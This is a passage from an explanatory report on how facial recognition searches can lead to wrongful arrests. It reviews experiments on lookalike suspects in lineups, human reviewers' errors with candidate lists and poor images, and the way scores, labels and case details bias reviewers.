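Police steered witnesses long before they had facial recognition, so the software may not be why a detective did so in St. Louis. The Washington Post presents the case as an example of how confidence in the software can shape an investigation, while the judge thought the detective was "over zealous" to solve the crime. Both explanations could be true. Nobody can say how often police steer witnesses after a face search, because without a recording, a coached identification leaves the same circled photograph and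 signature as a good one.

### When the suspect is a lookalike

A lineup can fail even when the witness saw the offender and the police follow every rule. According to Wessler, Detroit police obtained a warrant for Michael Oliver based on a false face match and a witness who picked his photo from a lineup with five fillers. Wessler's account doesn't suggest that anyone coached the witness, who could have picked Oliver because he looked more like the offender than the fillers did.

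Wells, who works at Iowa State University, argues that officers who put a face search result into a lineup may "trick" the witness without realising it. The software may have found someone so similar to the offender that many people couldn't tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he told The Washington Post. If he is right, a good memory is little protection, because a witness who remembers the offender's narrow chin and heavy eyebrows will look for them in the lineup, and the software has searched a whole gallery for a face that has them.

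After Porcha Woodruff's arrest, the city's third known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition, Detroit's police chief conceded that going straight from a search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup" by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect. *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* (Swarns, 2023) reports that one of the lawsuits against the city was by then demanding an end to the "facial recognition to line-up pipeline".

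An innocent person wrongly matched by a face search is bound to resemble the offender to some degree, because that is how the police found him. A witness may then choose him from a lineup because of the same resemblance. Other kinds of evidence don't create this problem. Fitzgerald gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint that belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. There was no reason to expect the two men to look alike, so a witness who had seen Daoud could have provided a real check on the fingerprint match.

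The same thing can happen without software. Fitzgerald also describes Thomas Haynesworth, whom one victim wrongly accused after seeing him on the street. Four more victims then picked him from lineups. If he looked enough like the attacker for one victim to mistake him, the others could make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A face search is designed to find such lookalikes, and it does so on a much larger scale.

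The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Keep the 1,000 illustrative lineups, but suppose that the innocent suspects are now lookalikes and that witnesses pick them 25 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Witnesses still pick 150 guilty suspects, but they also pick 175 innocent ones, and the chance that a chosen suspect is guilty is

150 / (150 + 175) = 46 per cent.

The witness's identification raises the chance of guilt from 30 per cent, but the person identified is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. The detective couldn't tell this from the procedure, because the witness, the form and the number of photographs are the same as before.

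### What happens in experiments

Argueta and colleagues tested the lookalike problem in 2026 with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, using police mug shots of Black men. For each "offender", the students studied one photograph and then sorted eight others into pictures of him and pictures of different men. They had to sort them all correctly before moving on, which usually took one to five minutes. After a minute's break, they looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man they had studied.

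Some lineups included the offender. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the innocent man whom facial recognition software ranked most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The five fillers stayed the same. They were moderately similar faces that the software had ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery.

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
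|---|---|---|---|
| The real offender | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest innocent man among 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest innocent man among 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest innocent man among about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often as with the smaller ones. If a suspect has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty before the lineup, these results imply that an identification raises that chance to about 74 per cent with the smallest gallery and 54 per cent with the largest. The illustrative figure of 25 per cent for lookalikes is somewhat higher than the students' error rate with any gallery. But the gallery in Williams's case held about 49 million images, and a larger gallery should contain closer lookalikes.

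The experiment used only six different lookalikes from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually convincing faces could account for much of the increase. The students had also studied clear portraits at leisure and took the test a minute later, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed a moving face months before. Even so, the students missed the real offender almost half the time. No human reviewer chose among the software's candidates, as one normally would in police work. The researchers doubt that a reviewer would change the result, because in a large gallery all the top candidates tend to look like the probe image.

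Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. When students picked someone from a lineup without the offender, their average confidence on a ten-point scale was 5.8 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the middle and largest galleries differed clearly. The averages also include students who picked a filler, and in the largest-gallery lineups these were about two-thirds of the students who picked anyone, so the averages can't show that the lookalikes in particular made students more confident.

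An earlier experiment, reported in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), compared witnesses with facial recognition software. The 237 participants watched six videos of real crimes, in which the offender's face was visible for an average of 8.5 seconds. After about 75 seconds of an unrelated task, they saw six photographs, which included either the offender or an innocent substitute whom other volunteers had rated as similar to him. FaceNet, an open-source program, compared frames from the videos with the same photographs. It was better than the participants at telling offenders from innocent suspects, in both the clearer and the less clear videos.

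The experiment does not show that the software is more trustworthy than the witness in general, because the innocent substitutes were not close lookalikes. The faces in the lineups had average similarity ratings of only about 17 to 35 on a scale of 0 to 100, and nobody had searched a large gallery for them. The experiment therefore did not cover the case where face searches do most harm, when the offender is missing from the gallery and a stranger closely resembles him. A witness who is less accurate than the software can still be a useful check on it by making different mistakes, but that is much less likely when the software has already chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the offender.

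Photo lineups may become less likely to catch a wrong match as facial recognition improves. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* cites recent work suggesting that when newer algorithms return the wrong face, it looks more plausible.

### Would better fillers help?

If a suspect resembles the offender too closely, police could look for fillers who resemble the suspect just as closely. Investigators normally choose fillers who fit the witness's description or look broadly like the suspect. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) reviews research on this choice, including an analysis that combined nine studies. In that analysis, witnesses picked innocent suspects less often when the fillers were highly rather than moderately similar to the suspect, and picked guilty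 suspects just as often.

But fillers can also look too much like the suspect. If one were the suspect's identical twin, even a witness with an excellent memory couldn't choose between them. When researchers blended faces with software to create very similar fillers, witnesses identified fewer guilty suspects. The US Department of Justice advises that fillers should be neither too similar nor too dissimilar, but McKinley and Peterson point out that this leaves a lot to the officer's judgment.

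Drawing the fillers from the same gallery as the suspect could reduce the unfairness that Argueta and colleagues built into their lineups, where only the suspect was the software's top choice. If the five fillers were equally good lookalikes, a mistaken witness would be less likely to pick the suspect. But it would also make guilty suspects harder to identify, and it would not protect an innocent suspect who is the best lookalike in the gallery.

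### Evidence before the lineup

A different approach is to be more careful about whom police put in a lineup. *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (Wells, Kovera and colleagues, 2020) recommends that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect a person of the specific crime before including them in an identification procedure. The American Psychology-Law Society commissioned the paper to update its 1998 advice.

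Whether a face match alone justifies a lineup is debatable, because the match is evidence only of a resemblance, which is what the lineup is meant to test. A 2026 Indiana law bars police from holding a lineup without other evidence if facial recognition has identified the suspect. Draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an expert body, likewise tells police not to rely solely on an eyewitness to corroborate a face search, according to Fitzgerald.

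The calculation supports gathering other evidence first. Suppose that phone records and a purchase near the scene have already raised the chance of guilt to 80 per cent. Even if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 25 per cent of the time, an identification raises it to 89 per cent. If the chance starts at only 5 per cent, perhaps because the offender probably isn't in the gallery, the same identification raises it to about 10 per cent. These figures are also illustrative. The order matters in practice too, because a witness's first answer is the most useful, and a detective who shows them a lookalike too early may spoil their memory for a later lineup that includes the real offender.

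Stewart and Kukucka say there is little regulation of police face searches, citing a 2024 paper by the psychologists Amanda Bergold and Margaret Bull Kovera on how the technology contributes to wrongful arrests. Kovera is also one of the six researchers who made the 2020 recommendations, which do not bind any police department.

Lineups can still provide useful evidence. Wixted and Mickes report that in the Houston study, witnesses who identified a suspect with high confidence were highly reliable. That finding also depends on a statistical model and may not hold for suspects whom software has chosen for their looks, but it is a good reason not to dismiss every eyewitness. A witness's failure to pick the suspect is also evidence. With the first set of illustrative figures, it lowers the chance that he is guilty from 30 to 18 per cent, and an explicit rejection like Wilson's should lower it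 further. Wilson correctly rejected a suspect found by a face search, and the police could have avoided the error by believing her.

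## How well can people pick the right face from a candidate list?

Before a witness sees a lineup, a reviewer has usually chosen the suspect from a candidate list. Unlike the witness, the reviewer can see both faces on the screen and does not have to remember either, but must still work out whether a difference between them comes from the camera, the lighting or the passing years, or means that the pictures show two people. Most people can recognise friends in bad light or in old photographs because they have seen them many times, in many conditions. A reviewer comparing two strangers has only the two pictures.

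The average person gets 20 to 30 per cent of such comparisons wrong, according to Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. In an experiment reported in *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*, people found the matching face 90.5 per cent of the time when both photographs were taken on the same day, but 76.1 per cent when they were taken months apart. With faces of another race, the figures were 83.7 and 70.6 per cent. The licence photo or mug shot in a police gallery may be years older than the crime.

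### The passport experiment

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people pick the right face from a list chosen by software. Australia's passport office runs face searches to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The researchers used commercial software to compare real application photographs with more than a million passport pictures, and kept the eight most similar faces for each applicant. On half of these lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, who corresponds to the offender in a police search. They then shuffled the faces.

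In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, deciding whether the applicant was there and, if so, picking the right face. They were correct on 45.1 per cent of the lists for adults, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and 39.0 per cent for children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but never found an applicant. The students did find some, but they also made many wrong choices. One of the researchers later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person reviewing such lists "chooses the wrong person 40 percent of the time".

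The two photographs of each adult were almost ten years apart on average, which made the applicants harder to recognise. But errors were about as common on lists that did not include the applicant, and ageing can't explain those. White and colleagues concluded that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are easier to confuse with the applicant than the ones people had picked by hand for earlier experiments.

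The second experiment included 24 passport officers, who checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day. They got 48.1 per cent right, while a comparison group of 48 untrained people, mostly students, got 47.6 per cent. Some officers had been in the job for a few months and one for 26 years, but length of service made no difference. Seven specialist facial examiners, who compared faces in suspected fraud cases, did better, with 69.1 per cent right. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked fewer wrong people. The experiment cannot show whether their advantage came from training, practice or natural ability, because there were only seven of them and the passport office had not selected them by a formal test.

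The applicant was on half the lists because the researchers needed enough true matches to measure accuracy in a short session. In police work the share is unknown, and it changes what a reviewer's choice is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer who sees a list with the offender on it picks the offender 50 per cent of the time and a wrong face 20 per cent of the time. When the offender is missing, the reviewer picks someone 50 per cent of the time. If the offender is on 500 of 1,000 lists, the reviewer makes 250 correct choices and 350 wrong ones, so the share of choices that are correct is

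250 / (250 + 350) = 42 per cent.

If the offender is on only 100 of the lists, the reviewer makes 50 correct choices and 470 wrong ones, so the share of choices that are correct falls to about 10 per cent, even though the reviewer is just as skilled. But when true matches are rare, people may become more willing to say that nobody matches, which would produce fewer false leads but also miss more offenders. White and colleagues suspected that passport staff would detect fewer true matches in their daily work than in the experiment, because by one estimate only 1 passport application in 400 was fraudulent.

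### What better software changes

The passport office's software, which was good for its time, put the right person among the top eight about 90 per cent of the time in a benchmark test on 1.6 million mug shots. A few years later, NIST, the American standards institute, found that with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches. A reviewer with a good probe image is therefore much more likely to have the right face at the top of the list today, provided the offender is in the gallery, so the 2015 percentages don't represent the error rate of a current police unit.

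Better software also finds closer lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, people were worse at picking the right face when it was there and at rejecting the list when it wasn't.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested how well people catch false matches made by four current commercial algorithms. They searched photographs of about 2,000 people for pairs of strangers whom the software would mistake for one person. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged twelve pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, without seeing any scores. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of false matches of a kind that occurs between once in 1,000 and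 once in 10,000 comparisons. They wrongly accepted 21 per cent of lookalikes so close that they occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches.

By these figures, a strict threshold is still worthwhile. Moving from the first kind of false match to the second makes false matches a hundred times rarer, while the share that reviewers fail to catch becomes two and a half times as large. But police searches often have no threshold, and a large gallery contains close lookalikes anyway. If the offender is missing from a gallery of a million people, the top-ranked stranger is about a one-in-a-million resemblance, closer than any the volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues expected people to do even worse with such faces. Their photographs were also sharp and evenly lit, unlike most stills from shop cameras. But they chose the hardest pairs in each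 range, so their volunteers' results are probably near the worst that untrained people would do on pictures of that quality.

The volunteers did reject about four in five of even the closest lookalikes, so human review is a real check. Part of the reason may be that people and software judge resemblance differently. When Towler and colleagues compared people with ten face recognition programs, the pairs of strangers that the programs rated most similar tended to look less alike to the people. That finding rests on only seven pairs, so it may not hold more widely.

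### Longer lists

The passport lists had eight faces, but police lists can be far longer. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, compared lists of different lengths, first with inexperienced reviewers and then with experienced face examiners employed by the Australian government. The examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups found the right person less often, chose wrong people more often, and were slower and less confident than with shorter lists.

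Reviewers' correct answers tended to come quickly, which suggests that the right face stood out to them. When no face did, they seem to have kept searching and eventually guessed. A longer list gives them more faces to guess from.

The Michigan examiner who picked out Robert Williams had more faces to consider than anyone in that experiment. According to Merino and colleagues, drawing on an expert report from his lawsuit, two algorithms each returned 243 faces. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other, which explains why the earlier accounts conflict. The gallery also held his current licence photo, which was on neither list. If Williams had been the thief, one might have expected this more recent picture to score well too.

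The Italian police system SARI always returns 50 faces from a database of more than 10 million images. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested 180 untrained people on imitations of SARI's screens. Each participant studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50, and could put any candidate next to the original. Participants were right 67 per cent of the time when the faces appeared together in a grid, 57 per cent when they appeared one at a time, and 56 per cent when they appeared in fours. On lists without the right person, participants wrongly chose someone 28 per cent of the time with the grid and about 40 per cent of the time with the other layouts.

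These participants did better than White's students despite the longer lists, but the two results are hard to compare. The Italian study used only 500 faces in all, many of them computer-generated, so the wrong candidates were probably less convincing than the closest faces among a million passport photos. The task also relied partly on memory, while a reviewer's task normally does not. Naser and colleagues say they used untrained volunteers partly because most of the system's operators are not experts in comparing faces either.

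### Poor pictures

Merino and colleagues measured how much detail people need to tell whether two photos show the same man. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mug shots, half of the same man and half of two different men. Software chose pairs that were hard to judge. One picture in each pair was sharp. The researchers shrank the other until the eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it for display. Participants had 15 seconds to answer on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", with "unsure" in the middle. An open-source face recognition program judged the same pairs.

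| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty score | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty score is 100 per cent if everyone answers a flat "yes" or "no", and 0 if everyone is unsure. It barely changed between 30 and 10 pixels, while accuracy fell by more than 15 points, so people did not seem to notice how much worse they were getting. Merino and colleagues describe the result at 5 pixels as below chance, but they counted "unsure" and late answers as wrong, so the result doesn't mean that participants would have done better by tossing a coin.

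At 10 pixels, the software was still right about 95 per cent of these pairs, while people were right about half the time. A reviewer therefore has little ability to correct the software's mistakes at that resolution. Forensic experts also struggle with poor images. Merino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 experts compared studio portraits with surveillance images. Their accuracy fell from 94–99 per cent on the best images to 45–54 per cent on the worst.

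### An examiner's comparison and a detective's glance

Expertise makes a large difference when the pictures are better. Towler and colleagues used a 2018 proficiency test for forensic laboratories, in which participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on an 11-point scale. Each person's score measured how reliably they rated pairs of the same person higher than pairs of different people, with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sixteen forensic examiners averaged 91.0 per cent, while 106 novices averaged 76.2 per cent. Most of the novices were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Nineteen laboratories that submitted a group answer averaged 97.4 per cent.

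The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair, and could use their laboratories' usual tools. They are trained to compare faces feature by feature instead of relying on an overall impression, which takes time. On another test, examiners did better than students when they had 30 seconds to look at each pair, but not when they had only two seconds. A detective who opens an email and glances from one face to the other is therefore not taking the time that even a trained examiner needs to do better than an untrained person.

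Some people are unusually good at this without any training. Psychologists call them *super-recognisers*, and some police forces recruit them. The 37 in Towler's study averaged 88.0 per cent on the proficiency test and took only 1.1 hours. Seven super-recognisers, six of whom also took the proficiency test, got 76 per cent right on White's candidate-list test, compared with 69 per cent for the examiners and 46 per cent for students. The groups were so small that the gap between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance. How strictly super-recognisers are selected also matters. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, a strictly selected group scored 73.4 per cent on White's test and a more loosely selected one scored 65.4 per cent.

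However, nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors on the proficiency test were confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made none of these more dangerous errors, and answered "inconclusive" 9.1 per cent of the time, against 0.3 per cent for the super-recognisers. Super-recognisers who worked for the police were even more inclined than civilian ones to answer "same person". An officer who is exceptionally good at recognising faces could therefore be right more often than colleagues and still be very persuasive when wrong.

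According to Stewart and Kukucka, many American agencies don't require people who use the software to have any training in comparing faces, and few users have it. Such training may or may not help, but the passport officers' results give little reason to think that people learn to compare faces just by doing the job.

### A lineup made up only of suspects

When a witness picks a filler from a lineup, police know the choice is wrong because fillers are known to be innocent. A candidate list has no fillers, so police can't count a reviewer's errors this way. If a reviewer guesses from a list of eight strangers, any choice gives police a name and looks like a successful search.

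In an experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, most people chose a face from the candidate list even though the right one was missing. The researchers showed 149 people a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates supposedly found by facial recognition. The candidates actually came from a reverse image search, and none was the robber. In a pilot test, other people had rated their resemblance to him at only about 3 to 4 out of 7. Even so, 110 participants picked one of the three, and only 37 said the robber was none of them. In a real investigation, each of those 110 choices would have sent police after an innocent man. Each candidate came with an invented confidence score, which may have encouraged people to choose.

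Rarely learning of their mistakes may also help explain why the passport officers did not improve with years of practice. White and colleagues cite research in which people became better at matching faces when told whether their answers were right. Police reviewers seldom get that feedback. If an investigation clears the person, the reviewer learns of the mistake only if someone reports back. If the detective drops the lead, nobody may ever know whether it was the right face.

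## Does the software's answer change what the reviewer sees?

Besides the faces and their rank order, many systems show a police reviewer a score for each candidate and any details on file, such as earlier convictions. Stewart and Kukucka warn that the scores could cause automation bias and that the personal details could cause contextual bias. In either case, the reviewer's opinion would no longer be an independent check on the search, because it would come partly from the search itself.

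### Rank order in fingerprint casework

The experiment closest to real police work used fingerprints. Examiners search a database for a match to a crime-scene mark, and the software returns a ranked list of similar prints, much as a face search does. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011; journal version 2012), Dror and Wertheim put altered lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

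Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 prints, and had to reach a decision on every print. The researchers added the true match to about half of the lists. They put it at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom, so that different examiners saw the same print in different positions.

In 55,200 comparisons, the examiners declared 49 false matches, mostly in the first two places on the list. Many of these were probably misclicks, because the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list. Without them, 12 false matches remained, also concentrated near the top.

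Similarity, rather than rank, may have caused these errors. The software put the prints most similar to the mark at the top, so the wrong prints there were also the hardest to reject. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made such errors even when the true match was lower on the same list. This doesn't rule out similarity as the cause, because the examiners judged each print separately and missed 27 per cent of the true matches. A close lookalike could have fooled an examiner who then overlooked the right print.

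A second experiment, with new prints, is a better test because the researchers scrambled the order of some lists, so that a print's rank no longer reflected its similarity to the mark. The examiners declared 31 false matches, which again clustered near the top. The researchers analysed the scrambled and ordinary lists together, but in the lists of ten, false matches were more common when the order was scrambled. Stewart and Kukucka's summary implies that the researchers shuffled all the search results, but in the first experiment they moved only the true match.

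Rank had a clearer effect on how long examiners looked, as they spent more time on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print was lower down. Overall, they missed the match about as often at the top (26.2 per cent) as at the bottom (26.3 per cent). But when they made a quick comparison, they were more likely to miss it if it was not at the top. In the second experiment, they also missed more true matches in the scrambled lists, though a third experiment found no such effect.

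Changing the scores influenced examiners less than changing the order did. The database held prints from only about 3,000 people, so it contained few close lookalikes. Examiners might make more false matches after searching a database of millions.

### Random scores and invented histories

Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar test with faces, the experiment in which 110 of 149 people picked a robber from three candidates although none of them was the robber. The participants, recruited online, played facial examiners and completed two tasks. In one, a supposed facial recognition program gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each candidate came with a short piece of personal history. The researchers assigned the scores and histories to the faces at random, so neither contained any real information.

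| Random information beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed people's similarity ratings by about one point on the seven-point scale between the highest-scored and lowest-scored faces, but did not change whom people accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 38 chose the man with the highest score and 37 chose the man with the lowest.

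The criminal history did change whom people chose. In that task 84 people picked someone, and 43 of them chose the man with convictions for similar crimes. Of all participants, including those who picked nobody, about 29 per cent accused him and 13 per cent accused the Coast Guard veteran. This kind of information is hard for police to avoid, because a gallery of mug shots consists of people they have arrested before. The histories affected the similarity ratings less, and the overall difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

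The experiment cannot show why the histories affected the choice and the scores did not. Scores of 84, 90 and 98 all sound high, so participants may have taken even the lowest as a good match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may be more persuasive than a number. They also point to a flaw in the design. The task with scores used only White faces and the task with histories used only Black faces, while 69 per cent of the participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and they are easier to sway when a comparison is hard.

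Twenty-two people accused the man who was in prison at the time of the crime. They may have noticed that he was a prisoner but missed the dates. Many participants were not reading closely, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. This inattention probably weakened the effects of the scores and histories.

None of the participants was a trained reviewer, but few real users are either. Stewart and Kukucka cite an American government audit that found only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Even expertise may offer little protection. In an earlier experiment they describe, fingerprint examiners reversed 17 per cent of their own past judgments after researchers led them to believe that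 the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In another, irrelevant information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. But professional face examiners are cautious about declaring a match, which should prevent some errors.

A more serious limit is that no list contained the robber, so the experiment cannot show how often real scores, which aren't random, would help a reviewer find the right person. It does show that random information can mislead people.

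Case information can also make two pieces of evidence seem more independent than they are. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated picture of the offender. The investigators thought the picture looked most like the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. A detective who compares the photographs again after a witness has picked the suspect may likewise see a stronger resemblance because of that choice.

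### A ready-made verdict on two photographs

After a reviewer chooses a candidate, the next person to check the match compares only two photographs and already knows the reviewer's choice. Most experiments on this situation come from research on passport gates, where software compares a traveller with a passport photo and an officer supervises.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), students at the University of Kent judged 210 pairs of faces that were already labelled on the screen as "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels themselves instead of using real software, making 60 per cent correct and 20 per cent wrong, and leaving the rest unresolved. They told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels and another 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

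| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct when the label was right | Correct when it was "unresolved" | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced even the students who were trying to ignore them. The bottom row shows the result most relevant to wrongful arrests. When two different people were labelled "unresolved", students told to check the labels mistook them for one person 31 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when the label was "same".

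Fysh and Bindemann then gave a third group reason to trust the labels. These students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the test, and in the first third they learned after each answer whether they were right. In the final part, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones when the two pictures showed the same person, and 39 points lower when they showed different people. The second figure is shaky because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that part, making 30 answers in all. Still, a long run of correct labels plausibly makes the next wrong one harder to notice, and the same could happen to police reviewers using software that is usually right.

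A label might distract people from the faces and make them worse at telling people apart, or it might lower how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tried to separate these two effects in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. In Maryland, 376 volunteers each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, using a seven-point scale from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw no labels, another saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and a third saw labels that supposedly came from a person. Each pair was labelled "same" in one version of the test and "different" in the other. The analysis left out 33 volunteers who had misjudged pictures of celebrities.

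| Label | Answered "same" when it was one person | Answered "same" when it was two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% |

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, gives one number for a person's ability to tell the pairs apart and another for how strict they are. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

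ability = z(H) − z(F)

strictness = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Ability was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with the label "different", differences small enough to be chance. Strictness was 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different", which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The volunteers could apparently tell the faces apart about equally well with or without labels, but the label "same" made them accept a weaker resemblance. This could also explain the higher similarity ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, since a person may give a face a higher rating without seeing it any differently.

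A lower standard makes the reviewer's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. By Howard's figures, an answer of "same" raises that chance to 61 per cent if the reviewer has seen no label, but to only 55 per cent if the reviewer has seen a label that reads "same". The label may itself be evidence, but a reviewer who has seen it adds less by agreeing than one who has not.

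Among the volunteers, 18 per cent distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8 per cent distrusted a computer's. Yet labels from the two sources influenced them almost equally. The label "same" instead of "different" raised the rate of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. So part of what looks like automation bias may be a tendency to go along with any earlier answer. This is a problem for second opinions such as the British investigating officer's, because these results suggest that the operator's opinion could lower the officer's standard for accepting a match as much as the software's would.

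### Scores or a plain yes or no?

The software in these experiments was imaginary and erred far more often than a good modern system. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the real output of an accurate program. Londoners judged 160 pairs of men's faces, of which only 16 showed two different people. They judged each pair first without help and then again with the program's answer, which was always correct. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and knew that a score above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

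Seeing a score and seeing only a verdict improved people's ability to tell the pairs apart by about the same amount. People who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from 0.5 and much less when it was close. People who saw only a verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, so they became too sure about the pairs on which the program had come closest to an error.

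The group with plain verdicts was also more inclined to answer "match", and made more mistakes on pairs that showed different people. This tendency had already appeared in the first 40 pairs, and it affected even the judgments people made before they saw the program's answer. Most of the verdicts were "match", so people may have come to expect that answer.

The verdicts may not have caused this tendency, because the two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed to begin with. A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without any software, leaned towards "match" more than the group with scores but did not differ significantly from the group with verdicts. The evidence that scores reduced the tendency to answer "match" is therefore stronger than the evidence that verdicts increased it.

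This seems to conflict with Stewart and Kukucka's finding that scores distorted similarity ratings, but their scores were random, while Mueller's were informative. Mueller's participants also had a threshold that separated all the true matches from all the mismatches. A police reviewer has no such guide when the search has no threshold and the gallery is full of lookalikes.

### Less time and harder faces

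Time pressure makes people rely on software more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, they answered "same" or "different", saw a simulated system's answer and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

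The system's help raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. The gain in accuracy was also largest after the shortest look. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Hua and colleagues had expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors as well. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44 per cent of its starting level when they had two seconds, 45 per cent when they had five and 31 per cent when they had ten. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

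People were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they had been unsure of their own. When they had only guessed, they switched on 30 per cent of the pairs the system got right and 33 per cent of those it got wrong. When they had been definitely sure, they switched on 6.7 per cent of each. These shares include pairs on which people already agreed with the system, so they don't measure exactly how well people caught its mistakes. Still, they suggest that people switched because they doubted themselves, and that they had little sense of when the system was wrong.

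Unlike these participants, a police reviewer rarely has only two seconds to compare the faces and can normally look at them again. But poor pictures may have a similar effect to a short look, because they also make the comparison harder. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which software influenced people more when masks partly covered the faces. A mask also partly covered the face in Christopher Gatlin's case.

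### People also overrule correct answers

People in these experiments did worse than the software helping them, so they were not simply obeying it but rejecting many of its correct answers. Nobody in Mueller's study got every pair right, although the program did and the participants knew that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in similar tests. Hua's participants scored more than 13 percentage points below the system they were using.

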